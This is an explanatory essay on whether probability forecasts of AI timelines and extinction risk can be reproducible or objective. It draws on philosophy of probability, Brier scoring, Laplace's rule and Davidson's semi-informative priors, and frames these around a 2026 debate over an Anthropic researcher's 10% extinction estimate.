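# Reproducibility and objectivity of probability forecasts for AI progress and risk

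## What it would mean for an AI forecast to be objective

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are often probabilities, such as a 50% chance that machines will match people at most kinds of work by a given year, or a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters publish such probabilities, and their answers to what looks like the same question can range from below 1% to above 95%. A forecast is objective, in the sense used here, if independent people with the same evidence would arrive at the same probability. The philosophy of probability, statistics and research on forecasting all bear on whether AI forecasts can meet that standard.

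The question reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (roughly, how to make AI systems act as people intend), publicly backed him. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, the figure was his own, not Anthropic's, and he called the risk from present models low. MyJoyOnline noted that he did not explain how extinction would come about.

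Critics replied that the number measures nothing. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that it was not based on any data, model or observation, though he granted that a credence (a person's degree of belief in a claim, as a number from 0 to 1) can help people compare and update beliefs. Xataka's *Están jugando con nuestras vidas* said the 10% might as well have been 90% or 0%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make the fullest case in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that no validated method produces such figures.

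### What a probability forecast contains

A probability forecast consists of an event, a deadline and a number. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with insisting on the first two. For example, no outcome can count against the claim "Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis" until somebody defines a currency crisis and names a date.

Within days, others were repeating Hubinger's figure with the wrong deadline. Hubinger had written of the next decade, but Shendruk and The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) both gave the figure as a chance of destruction by 2030, perhaps because Coxon had written of the end of the decade. The difference matters because, if the danger were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance for the whole period would come to only about 4% for the first four. Hubinger also gave only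 a lower bound, and "more than 10%" is consistent with a credence of either 11% or 90%.

Most forecasts in this field concern one of three things. The first is the timeline, a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance by 2029, 50% by 2036 and 80% by 2060. The stated level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people. Definitions of AGI differ, and a stricter one gives a later date even when forecasters agree about the technology. The second is the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Estimates range from weeks to decades.

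The third is p(doom), short for "probability of doom", an informal term for someone's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* (Poole, 2025) calls it a pseudo-scientific way of stating the strength of a belief. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the two estimates side by side, but they describe the outcome differently, so readers can't tell from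 the numbers whether the two men disagree.

### Four meanings of "objective"

A forecast might be objective because it states a chance, meaning a probability that is a feature of the world and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Suppose a cheat has weighted a die so that it lands on six half the time. The chance of a six is 1/2. But a newcomer with no reason to suspect the die has evidence that supports 1/6, and every other such newcomer would reasonably say 1/6 too.

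In a criminal trial, the defendant either committed the crime or did not, so the chance that they did is already 0 or 1. Jurors still have to judge how strongly the testimony, the fingerprints and the alibi support guilt. One could hold that this question has a single right answer, the credence that the evidence warrants, regardless of who evaluates it. Agreement among the jurors does not guarantee that they have found it, since twelve people who share a prejudice against the defendant can all arrive at 95% when the evidence warrants 40%.

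Suppose two doctors examine the same patient separately, and each put the probability that a lump is malignant at 30%. Their estimate is objective in the sense that it does not depend on which doctor the patient saw. But both may have trained on the same outdated tables, and perhaps only 10% of the patients to whom they assign a 30% probability have cancer.

When a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, and its other percentages match in the same way. This match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. It is the most tangible kind of objectivity because anyone can check it, but it does not determine a single probability for tomorrow. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. One service forecasts 30% every day. Another forecasts 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the days in the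 first group and 10% in the second. Both services are perfectly calibrated, even though they give different probabilities every day.

The critics of September 2026 made several different objections. Shendruk contrasts p(doom) with rain forecasts and air-crash statistics, and complains that extinction offers no comparable data. This is true, but the evidence may still justify some level of confidence, as it can in court, where nobody measures guilt either. Xataka makes a much stronger claim, that 10% could as well be 90% or 0%. That would require everything known about AI to favour no number over any other, which the absence of a measurement does not establish.

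The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times, argues that predictions vary widely because the forecasters are clueless, and that the predictions therefore reveal little about the world. The disagreement does show that forecasters share no method that delivers one number, but some of them may still have good grounds, because a crowd of guessers with one well-informed member would disagree about as much. Véliz herself judges some estimates to be better supported than others, adding that superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions, are probably closer to the truth with their much lower estimates. Axios objected instead that the warnings cannot be checked, calling them "impossible to validate or appraise".

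Some of the disagreement came from people mistaking one kind of number for another. Axios explained that people inside AI companies can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside these companies compared it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug, where a percentage normally rests on tests and counts.

### Repeating a forecast

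Chances and warranted credences are hard to observe directly. It is easier to check whether a second attempt produces the same number, so reproducibility is a natural place to look for objectivity. There are three ways to make the second attempt, and a forecast can be reproducible in one way but not the others.

The simplest test of reproducibility is to ask the same person again. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) raises the 3.38% that Robins had published just over a year earlier to 17.42%, which moves the odds from about 1:29 to about 1:5. It would be unfair to call this a failed repetition, because new evidence accounted for part of the change and forecasters should respond to evidence. A fair test asks the question twice with nothing learned in between, or asks it in two wordings that mean the same thing. Still, two decimal places look odd for a figure that can rise fivefold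 in a year, since they don't show that repeating the calculation or consulting the same feeling would give the same number.

Another test is to give the same evidence to other people. Surveys only approximate this. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites one, which he dates to December 2024, in which a quarter of the researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half put it at 10% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. But the researchers in such a survey have read different papers and worked on different systems, so the spread reflects differences in what they know as well as in how they interpret it. Only differences in interpretation count against the idea that evidence determines a single probability. To separate the two, an experimenter has to get the forecasters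 to share what they know and then see how much of the gap remains.

The remaining test changes the method. Even for a risk with a physical theory behind it, different methods can give very different answers. Jean-Marc Salotti used impacts on the Moon to estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in the next century, and got about 1 in 300 million. The philosopher Toby Ord puts extinction by asteroid at 1 in a million, with considerable uncertainty, as ScienceAlert reports. The estimates differ by a factor of 300, but both are so small that the gap will worry few people. The same factor around an estimate of 10% would span the range from a top political priority to a negligible risk.

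Passing one test is weak evidence that a forecast would pass the others. A forecaster can give the same number for years without persuading anyone else. A computer model can return the same result on every run, while a colleague who builds another model from the same data gets a different one. The members of a profession can agree because they all learned the same technique.

### Why agreement needs independence

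If two strangers who have never met describe the same car leaving a robbery, the match is strong evidence, because it would be a strange coincidence if they had both made the same mistake. If one of them heard the description from the other, the match adds almost nothing. Forecasts work in the same way, and statistics puts a size on the effect. Suppose that all forecasters make errors of the same typical size and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of *n* forecasts is then only as precise as the average of

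*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

fully independent ones. With *r* at 0, a hundred forecasters count as a hundred. With *r* at 0.5, they count as two.

Forecasters can lose their independence by talking to each other, by deferring to people they respect, or by having entered the field because the same few books convinced them. The alarm of September 2026 is an example. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, joined Coxon and Hubinger and wrote that concern generally rises with seniority, according to Axios. All three are from one company, whose staff see the same unreleased models and discuss them with each other. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, in Talking Points Memo, complains more broadly that the estimates come from a small and unusual community that has no framework for assigning them.

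Sharing evidence is a milder problem than copying conclusions. If two people study the same test results separately and reach the same view, their agreement gives some assurance that neither has blundered, but the results are still only one body of evidence.

How much averaging helps also depends on how independent the experts' errors are. Averaging tends to cancel errors that fall on both sides of the truth, but it leaves any error the experts share at full size. Shendruk's objection that combining experts' predictions only turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number is therefore right about shared errors but wrong about errors that fall on both sides. A group with a shared error can converge on a figure, repeat it every year and still be far off, like the doctors with their old tables. Their agreement shows that they are reading the evidence alike, but the forecasts have to be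 compared with outcomes to find out whether they are reading it correctly.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Checking probability forecasts against outcomes requires many forecasts. If someone correctly assigns a 10% probability to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten should happen, though anything from four to sixteen could easily be due to chance. The outcome of a single event is very weak evidence about whether 10% was right.

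Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve, since the service that announces 30% every morning has it. A scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known, accounts for both calibration and how informative the forecasts are. The most common is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. In the town with two weather services, the one that always announces 30% averages 0.21 and its rival averages 0.09.

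The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the credence they really hold. Someone who privately believes 70% and states 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the same person would do better by claiming certainty, with an expected score of 0.30 instead of 0.42 for stating 70%.

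The same scoring rule can be applied to forecasts of extinction, but people can record the scores only if extinction does not happen. Suppose Hubinger's figure is exactly 10%. If people are still around in September 2036, he scores 0.01, a colleague who said 50% scores 0.25, and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001. If they are not, he scores 0.81. Any scorecard that people can read will therefore rank the lowest forecast first, however reasonable the higher ones were on the evidence of 2026. Harford observes that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" for this event. As a partial solution, he suggests forecasting smaller losses from AI, in money or in lives, which people can observe and from which they may learn something about the larger risks. Forecasters can build up a record on these smaller losses, but using it to support a probability of extinction assumes that skill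 at forecasting them carries over to forecasting extinction.

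## What a probability means for an event that happens once

Suppose a forecaster says in late 2026 that there is a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. By 2031 AGI will either have arrived or not, and nobody can rerun those four years to see how often it arrives. The 20% is a single-case probability, a probability for an event that can happen only once. Philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about what such a number means. Under some accounts, two forecasters who give different numbers can't both be right. Under others, neither has made a mistake, and under one, both forecasts are meaningless.

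### Frequencies

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay attacking the use of p(doom), starts from Graunt because anyone with the same records could check his calculation. Frequentists take this kind of number as the model for all probability. John Venn argued in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that probability applies to long series of cases, in which individual cases vary unpredictably but the proportions become stable.

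In *Probability, Statistics and Truth* (1928), Richard von Mises defined probability only for what he called a collective, an endless series in which the frequency of the outcome approaches a fixed limit. The limit must also be the same in any part of the series picked out without knowing the outcomes in advance, so that no gambling system works. The probability is this limit. Von Mises insisted that a particular man of forty therefore has no probability of dying this year. Insurers can find that about 1.1% of insured men of his age die within the year, but that figure describes the group. By this standard, "a 20% chance of AGI by 2030" is neither accurate nor inaccurate, because there is no series for it to describe.

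Hans Reichenbach, also a frequentist, thought this too strict, since doctors and gamblers have to act on single cases. In *The Theory of Probability* (1935), he let them assign a case the frequency found in some class it belongs to. Acting on that number is a kind of bet, and the bets will succeed in the long run if they keep to the policy. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A follower of Reichenbach would ask our forecaster which class the 20% came from. The forecaster could answer "technologies at this stage of development, a fifth of which arrived within four years" if there were statistics to support it.

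The forecaster might instead point to their record of good calibration, which is based on real frequencies. But as the Cosmos Institute points out, calibration is a property of a forecaster's general policy, not of any one estimate.

### Propensities

Karl Popper gave up frequentism in the 1950s because of a problem about dice. Suppose a loaded die lands on six a quarter of the time, and somebody adds two or three throws of a fair die to a very long series of throws of the loaded one. The frequency of sixes in the series is still 1/4, but the probability of a six on each throw of the fair die is surely 1/6. Popper concluded in *The Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (1959) that a probability is a tendency, or propensity, of the set-up that produces the outcomes, and that the frequencies are evidence of it. A set-up has this tendency even if it runs only once, so single cases have probabilities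 too. A propensity is one way of understanding what the previous section called a chance.

For AGI, the set-up would be the world of late 2026, with its laboratories, chip factories, research budgets and laws, and the 20% would measure how strongly that world tends to produce AGI within four years. This makes the forecast a claim about the world rather than about the forecaster's beliefs. Such a claim is very hard to check, because the usual way to measure a propensity is to repeat the experiment, and this one can't be repeated.

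It is also unclear how much of the world to count as part of the set-up. Under a loose description ("a rich industry is trying to build AGI"), the propensity might be 20%. If the description includes every unpublished result and every decision managers have already made, the outcome may be nearly settled, and the propensity would be close to 0% or 100%. In that case 20% is wrong as a statement of chance, though it could still be a sensible degree of belief for an outsider.

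### Credences and the Dutch book

Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926), and Bruno de Finetti, in *Foresight* (1937), treated a probability as a person's degree of belief. One can measure it, roughly, by the price at which that person would be willing to buy or sell a bet. On this view, our forecaster's 20% means that they consider 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. De Finetti summed up the view as "Probability does not exist", meaning that it does not exist outside people's minds.

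Credences still have to be consistent with each other, because inconsistent ones expose a forecaster to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Let A be the claim that AGI arrives by the end of 2030. Suppose someone pays 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and another 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is false. Exactly one ticket will win, so they get back 1 of the 1.20 they spent and lose 0.20 whether or not AGI arrives. If they had valued each ticket at 0.40, a bookmaker could have bought both from them for 0.80 and collected 1, and they would again have lost 0.20. The two prices must add up to 1 to avoid a certain loss, so a forecaster who gives A 20% must give not-A 80%.

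The same reasoning applies to mistakes that people could actually make about timelines. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 15% chance of arriving by 2035. A bookmaker sells them a ticket for 0.20 that pays 1 if AGI arrives by 2030, and buys from them a ticket for 0.15 that pays 1 if it arrives by 2035. They are now down 0.05. If AGI arrives by 2030, the two payouts cancel out, and if it hasn't arrived by 2035, neither ticket pays, so they lose 0.05 either way. If it arrives between 2031 and 2035, they also owe the bookmaker 1.

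One can object that a sensible person would refuse such bets, and that nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction. Defenders reply that the money only illustrates an inconsistency, since the person values the same prospect differently depending on how someone presents it. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) reaches a similar result without a bookmaker. It shows that anyone whose preferences among actions obey certain consistency rules acts as if they had a single set of probabilities and a scale for how much they value each outcome.

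But this account requires only that a person's credences be consistent. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a credence of 20% and someone who gives it 90% can both be coherent. The Cosmos Institute makes the same complaint about people whose p(doom) is 50% and 95%, and its essay infers that such claims tell you nothing about the world. That goes too far, because although coherence alone gives no reason to think that someone's credences respond to evidence, there can be other reasons. A doctor's credence that a patient will recover is also a state of the doctor's mind, and patients rightly want to hear it because they have reason to think that the doctor's mind responds to evidence.

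### Symmetry and maximum entropy

Objective Bayesians add rules until the evidence fixes the credence. Edwin Jaynes, a physicist, asked his readers to imagine programming a robot to reason, and required that it assign the same probabilities whenever it has the same information. If the information treats several possibilities alike, the robot must give them equal probabilities. If the information is lopsided, the robot should pick the distribution that fits it and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. Jaynes measured this with entropy,

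*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of possibility *i*. Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal. In one of his examples the robot learns only that a die's average throw is 4.5, when a fair die would average 3.5. Of all the distributions with that average, the one with the most entropy gives a one about 5% and a six about 35%, with the other faces in between. Anyone who accepts the rule and has this information will get those numbers, which is reproducibility in a strong form.

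Jon Williamson's *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010) sets three requirements for credences. They must obey the laws of probability, match known chances, and otherwise be spread close to evenly over the basic possibilities.

The probability depends on which possibilities we count as basic. If they are "AGI by 2030" and "no AGI by 2030", treating them as equally likely gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 50%. If they are "by 2030", "2031 to 2040", "2041 to 2050", "after 2050" and "never", the probability is 20%. That matches our forecaster's number, but it comes from dividing the possibilities into five, not from evidence about AI.

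Quantities raise the same difficulty. Suppose, using invented figures, that two forecasters know only that training AGI takes between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that developers will reach 10²⁸ by 2030. Both can spread their credence evenly and still disagree about the probability that 10²⁸ is enough. Spreading it evenly over the exponents, from 26 to 30, gives 50%, because 28 is halfway. Spreading it evenly over the number of operations gives about 1%, because 10²⁸ is a hundredth of 10³⁰.

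Jaynes's partial answer was to look for the distribution that stays the same under changes that ought not to matter, such as a change of units. For quantities whose scale is unknown, this favours spreading credence over the exponents. The method works well when people agree about which changes ought not to matter, but forecasters arguing about when AGI will arrive would in large part be arguing about exactly that.

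### From chance to credence

David Lewis thought that chances and credences both exist, and proposed a rule to connect them in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). He called it the Principal Principle. If *Cr* is a reasonable person's initial credence, *x* is a possible value for the chance of A at some time, and *E* is any other admissible evidence, then

*Cr*(A | the chance of A is *x*, and *E*) = *x*.

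If you know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should be 50% confident in heads, whatever else you know about coins. Admissible evidence bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. A reliable newspaper from 2031 would be inadmissible evidence about whether AGI arrives by 2030, because you could justifiably believe its report and ignore the chance.

Nobody knows the chance of AGI by 2030, so a forecaster has to average over the possibilities. Two forecasters can arrive at the same probability from different beliefs, and readers can't tell from the number alone which beliefs a forecaster holds. Suppose one forecaster is sure that the chance is 20%. Another thinks the matter is already settled, because current methods either will or won't be enough, and is 20% confident that they will. Both have a credence of 20%, but they would respond very differently to the same news.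 If a trustworthy insider reported that current methods are enough, the second forecaster would go almost to 100%, while the first, who thinks a lot still depends on luck, might move only a little.

The principle therefore does very little to bring forecasters' probabilities closer together unless they already agree about the chances. It also leaves open whether the evidence supports only one rational credence. Roger White argued in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) that people with the same evidence cannot rationally hold opposite beliefs. Suppose the evidence in a trial permitted belief in either the defendant's guilt or their innocence. Both beliefs would be equally rational, so a juror who studied the evidence for weeks would have no better way of reaching the truth than one who took a pill that produced one of the two beliefs at random. That conclusion seems absurd. The view that a body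 of evidence supports exactly one rational attitude to any claim is usually called uniqueness, and White's opponents, who reject it, are called permissivists.

Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that people bring different standards to the evidence, for example in how much they favour simple theories. Someone who has thought about their standards and trusts them doesn't regard the resulting belief as arbitrary, even if they accept that another reasonable person has different standards. Uniqueness also seems implausible for exact numbers. It implies that if 20% is the rational credence in AGI by 2030, someone with the same evidence who says 21% has made an error, and it's hard to see what the error could be.

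This dispute affects whether forecasts can be objective. If uniqueness is true, disagreement between people with the same evidence always means that somebody has misjudged it, whereas permissivism allows that nobody has. But permissivism comes in degrees. Someone could hold that the evidence about AGI permits any probability from 15% to 25% and still say that 90% is a mistake. Such a modest permissivism would not make estimates as far apart as those of p(doom) all reasonable.

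### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency a forecaster uses as the probability of a new one. Venn recognized that every case belongs to many such sets. Suppose a woman of sixty smokes and runs marathons, that 2% of smokers her age die within a year, and that 0.5% of marathon runners do. Her probability of dying within a year depends on whether the forecaster classes her as a smoker or a marathon runner, and there may be too few people who are both to estimate a rate for them. Reichenbach's advice to take the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't determine which of the two to use.

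The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects everyone, not only frequentists. Those who rely on symmetry have to choose a list of possibilities, as the AGI example showed. Those who rely on propensities have to say what counts as the same set-up. Subjectivists who ask only for coherence escape the problem, but Hájek objects that an account that lets you believe anything coherent leaves it unclear why probabilities should guide anybody's actions. If subjectivists add that credences ought to follow known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies, and the problem returns.

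Hájek thinks part of the problem can be dissolved. On his view, AGI by 2030 has a probability only given some description, just as a city has a distance only from some other place. Forecasters who start from different descriptions therefore needn't contradict each other. He concedes that the practical problem remains, since a person who has to act must still decide which description to use.

The Cosmos Institute applies the argument to extinction caused by AI. One could class it as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each class suggests a different probability, and the Institute concludes that there is no principled way to choose among them. A later section covers whether such an outcome has any usable reference class. Hájek's general argument can't show that AI forecasts are especially bad, because it applies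 equally to the woman's life insurance. Her insurer copes because it has many cases and because the sensible ways of classing her give answers within a factor of four. For AGI, one would want to know how far apart the sensible answers are.

### Laplace's rule and the arrival of AGI

The simplest calculation uses only a count of failures. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident somebody should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day is a trial with the same unknown probability of success, *p*, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally credible before any evidence comes in. This starting distribution of credence is called a prior.

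For AGI, treat each year of research as a trial. Averaged over all values of *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that, after *n* failures, the next *m* trials will fail too:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

Most histories of AI begin with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting each year from then to 2026 as a failure gives 70 failures, so the probability of no AGI in the next ten years is 71/81, and the probability of AGI is about 12%. But one could argue that serious work began in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the present boom. That gives 14 failures, so the probability of no AGI in the next ten years is 15/25, and the probability of AGI is 40%. The probability of AGI by the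 end of 2030, taken as four years away, is 5% counting from 1956 and 21% counting from 2012.

Both calculations assume that AGI hasn't arrived yet, which some people dispute. If those people are right, the last trial was a success and there is no arrival left to forecast. The results therefore depend on how AGI is defined, even though the method seems to use no information about AI.

Anyone can reproduce the arithmetic, but the choice of starting year can more than triple the answer. Earlier failures are evidence about the chance of success now only if the earlier attempts had the same goal and took place in roughly the same conditions. Choosing between 1956 and 2012 is therefore another case of the reference class problem.

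### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough attempt to handle these choices systematically, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). By AGI he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards received only a yearly report on how many researchers and how much computing power the field was using, and whether it had produced AGI. He then asked what probability that person should give to AGI by 2036.

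Laplace's rule, applied to 64 failures up to 2020, gives 20%. Davidson thought this much too high, and the rule's estimates for the start of the period show why. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that, by the same rule, the people at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. The ten-year figure also depends on the length chosen for a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials. Davidson also remarks, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, that one could replace AGI with building a ladder to the moon, or touching a goat, and get the same predictions.

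He kept Laplace's trials but opened up four choices that the rule makes silently: the starting date, what counts as a trial, the probability that the first trial succeeds, and how fast that probability falls as failures accumulate. He controlled the speed with a number of "virtual successes", imaginary earlier observations that steady the estimate. In Epoch AI's example, a forecaster starts at 1/100 and sees a hundred failures. With one virtual success the probability for the next trial falls to 1/200, and with ten it falls only to 1/110. Davidson mostly used one. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, Laplace's formula then becomes

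(*N* − 1 + *n*) / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*),

and setting *N* to 2 gives back the original.

A low first-trial probability goes a long way towards curing the trouble with starting dates. Here is what the formula gives for AGI in the ten years after 2026, with each calendar year as a trial:

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
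| 1/100 | 6% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

A forecaster who starts with Laplace's 1/2 gets nearly all their doubt from the failures, so the number of failures matters a great deal. A forecaster who starts with 1/300 is already doubtful, so fifty-odd extra failures make little difference. Forecasters can still disagree, but now about which row of the table to use instead of which column, and the result depends mainly on how hard AGI should have looked before anyone tried to build it.

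Davidson used four reference classes to estimate the probability of AGI by 2036, choosing some that point to high probabilities and some that point to low ones. He put the most trust in the class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 scientific and technological successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and judged that AGI had at least a 5% chance of arriving in its first 50 years, which comes to at least 1% by 2036. His second class was technology that transforms work and society. He counted two cases in ten thousand years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and got a ceiling of 9% after allowing for the faster pace of modern progress. He got the same ceiling from a third class, the other exciting technologies that scientists are pursuing, because a forecaster who gives all of them high probabilities will predict far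 more breakthroughs than usually happen. He got 6% from the record of famous mathematical conjectures, but gave this class the least weight because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

Davidson settled on a first-trial probability of 1/300, with 1/1000 and 1/100 as reasonable extremes. That gave a 4% probability by 2036, with a range of 1% to 9%. He called all the arguments behind these figures fairly weak and said that someone could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

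A calendar year counts as one trial however much work is done in it, so he also tried two other definitions of a trial. One was a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers had spent on AI, and the other was a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest system. Both quantities were growing fast, so these definitions gave more trials before 2036. The central estimate rose to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. He used percentage increases instead of fixed amounts for much the same reason that one might spread credence over exponents in the training example. Fixed amounts would have put almost all the probability in a range of effort spanning only one or two powers of ten, and he didn't think anyone knew enough to be that specific.

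His final estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. It was a weighted average of these models, with 10% of the initial weight on AGI being impossible. Other inputs he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18%. He said he set the weights by intuition. He wrote that the probabilities "represent reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances", and he expected different people using the framework to get different results. He also published a tool that lets readers enter their own numbers. The same inputs always give the same output, so readers who get different results can compare their inputs to see where they disagree.

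The person in isolation also doesn't know how capable AI systems are or how fast they are improving, which many forecasters would regard as the best evidence. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose, offering the 8% as a prior for others to update. He warned that it was probably too high for the next few years, since the systems of 2021 were so far from AGI. A forecaster in 2026 has five more years of such evidence to add, but the framework doesn't determine how much weight to give it.

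Several academics reviewed the work, and some proposed further reference classes. Davidson lists a few: hard business problems, the years between the first idea of a technology and its realisation, and extremely difficult ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. This illustrates Hájek's point that a careful author can pick four classes, explain each, and still have careful readers propose others.

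The economist Robin Hanson worried that in the simple version of the model, AGI is never more likely to arrive in a later year than in an earlier one. If the true probability is low at first and peaks some decades in, the model's errors will be largest for early dates, including the years up to 2036. Davidson did test models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, AGI had a much lower chance of arriving in the first years of research, but after a few decades the yearly probabilities were within a factor of two of his own.

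Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed a draft that gave a central estimate of 7.3%. They thought the decimal place was absurd because the question was vague and many of the inputs were judgement calls, and they wanted a wider range. They also suggested that no exact number might be rational here, and that a forecaster should instead hold an imprecise credence, say from 5% to 30%. Such a forecaster would buy a one-dollar ticket on AGI for less than 5 cents, sell one for more than 30 cents, and decline to trade at prices in between.

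The computer scientist Joseph Halpern similarly objected that a single number can't distinguish a coin you know to be fair from one whose bias you know nothing about, because you would give heads a 50% chance in both cases. Averaging many models into a single estimate of 8% loses the same information. He accepted that the estimate was about as reasonable as any other if one had to give a single figure, but he wouldn't have bet money on it.

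The lost information makes no difference to a one-off decision if you simply maximise expected value, but it can if you are more cautious. Suppose a precaution costs 9 and saves 100 if AGI arrives by 2036. At 8% the expected saving is 8, so the precaution isn't worth buying. But suppose you also take 1% and 18% seriously and want to keep your largest possible regret small. Skipping the precaution means missing an expected gain of 9 if 18% is right, while buying it means an expected loss of 8 if 1% is right, so you buy it. Halpern favours a rule of this kind that puts weights on the different probabilities, and applying it requires the whole range, not just the 8%.

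## When Bayesian forecasters must come to agree

People with coherent credences can start from very different priors. Bayesians have long argued that this hardly matters, because enough shared evidence will bring their credences together. Several theorems make this argument precise. They are most useful for events that repeat, such as coin tosses.

### Coins and exchangeability

Suppose Anna and Ben are about to watch a long series of tosses of a bent coin. Neither knows how it is bent, but both think that the order of the results is irrelevant: for each of them, heads-heads-tails is exactly as probable as tails-heads-heads. De Finetti called such a series exchangeable. He proved that if someone regards an endless series as exchangeable, there is a distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that their probability for any particular run of *n* tosses with *k* heads is

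∫ *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(*p*).

This is the formula for a coin with a fixed but unknown probability of heads, *p*, when the person's prior for *p* is μ. Anna and Ben must therefore bet as if there were such a *p*, even if they agree with de Finetti that probabilities exist only in people's minds. They must also be certain that the proportion of heads will approach a limit, which is *p*. De Finetti called it a chance, as *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) notes, while the statistician I. J. Good called it an objective probability.

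Now suppose their priors clash. A convenient family of priors for *p* is the beta distribution. Someone with the prior Beta(*a*, *b*) reasons as if they had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails, so after *r* heads in *n* real tosses their probability of heads on the next toss is

(*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *a* and *b* are both 1. Anna starts from Beta(1, 9) and expects heads 10% of the time. Ben starts from Beta(9, 1) and expects heads 90% of the time. After ten tosses with three heads, Anna's forecast is 20% and Ben's is 60%. After 1,000 tosses with 300 heads, hers is 29.8% and his is 30.6%. The gap between them after *n* tosses is 8/(10 + *n*) whatever the results, so it shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, which statisticians describe as the priors "washing out".

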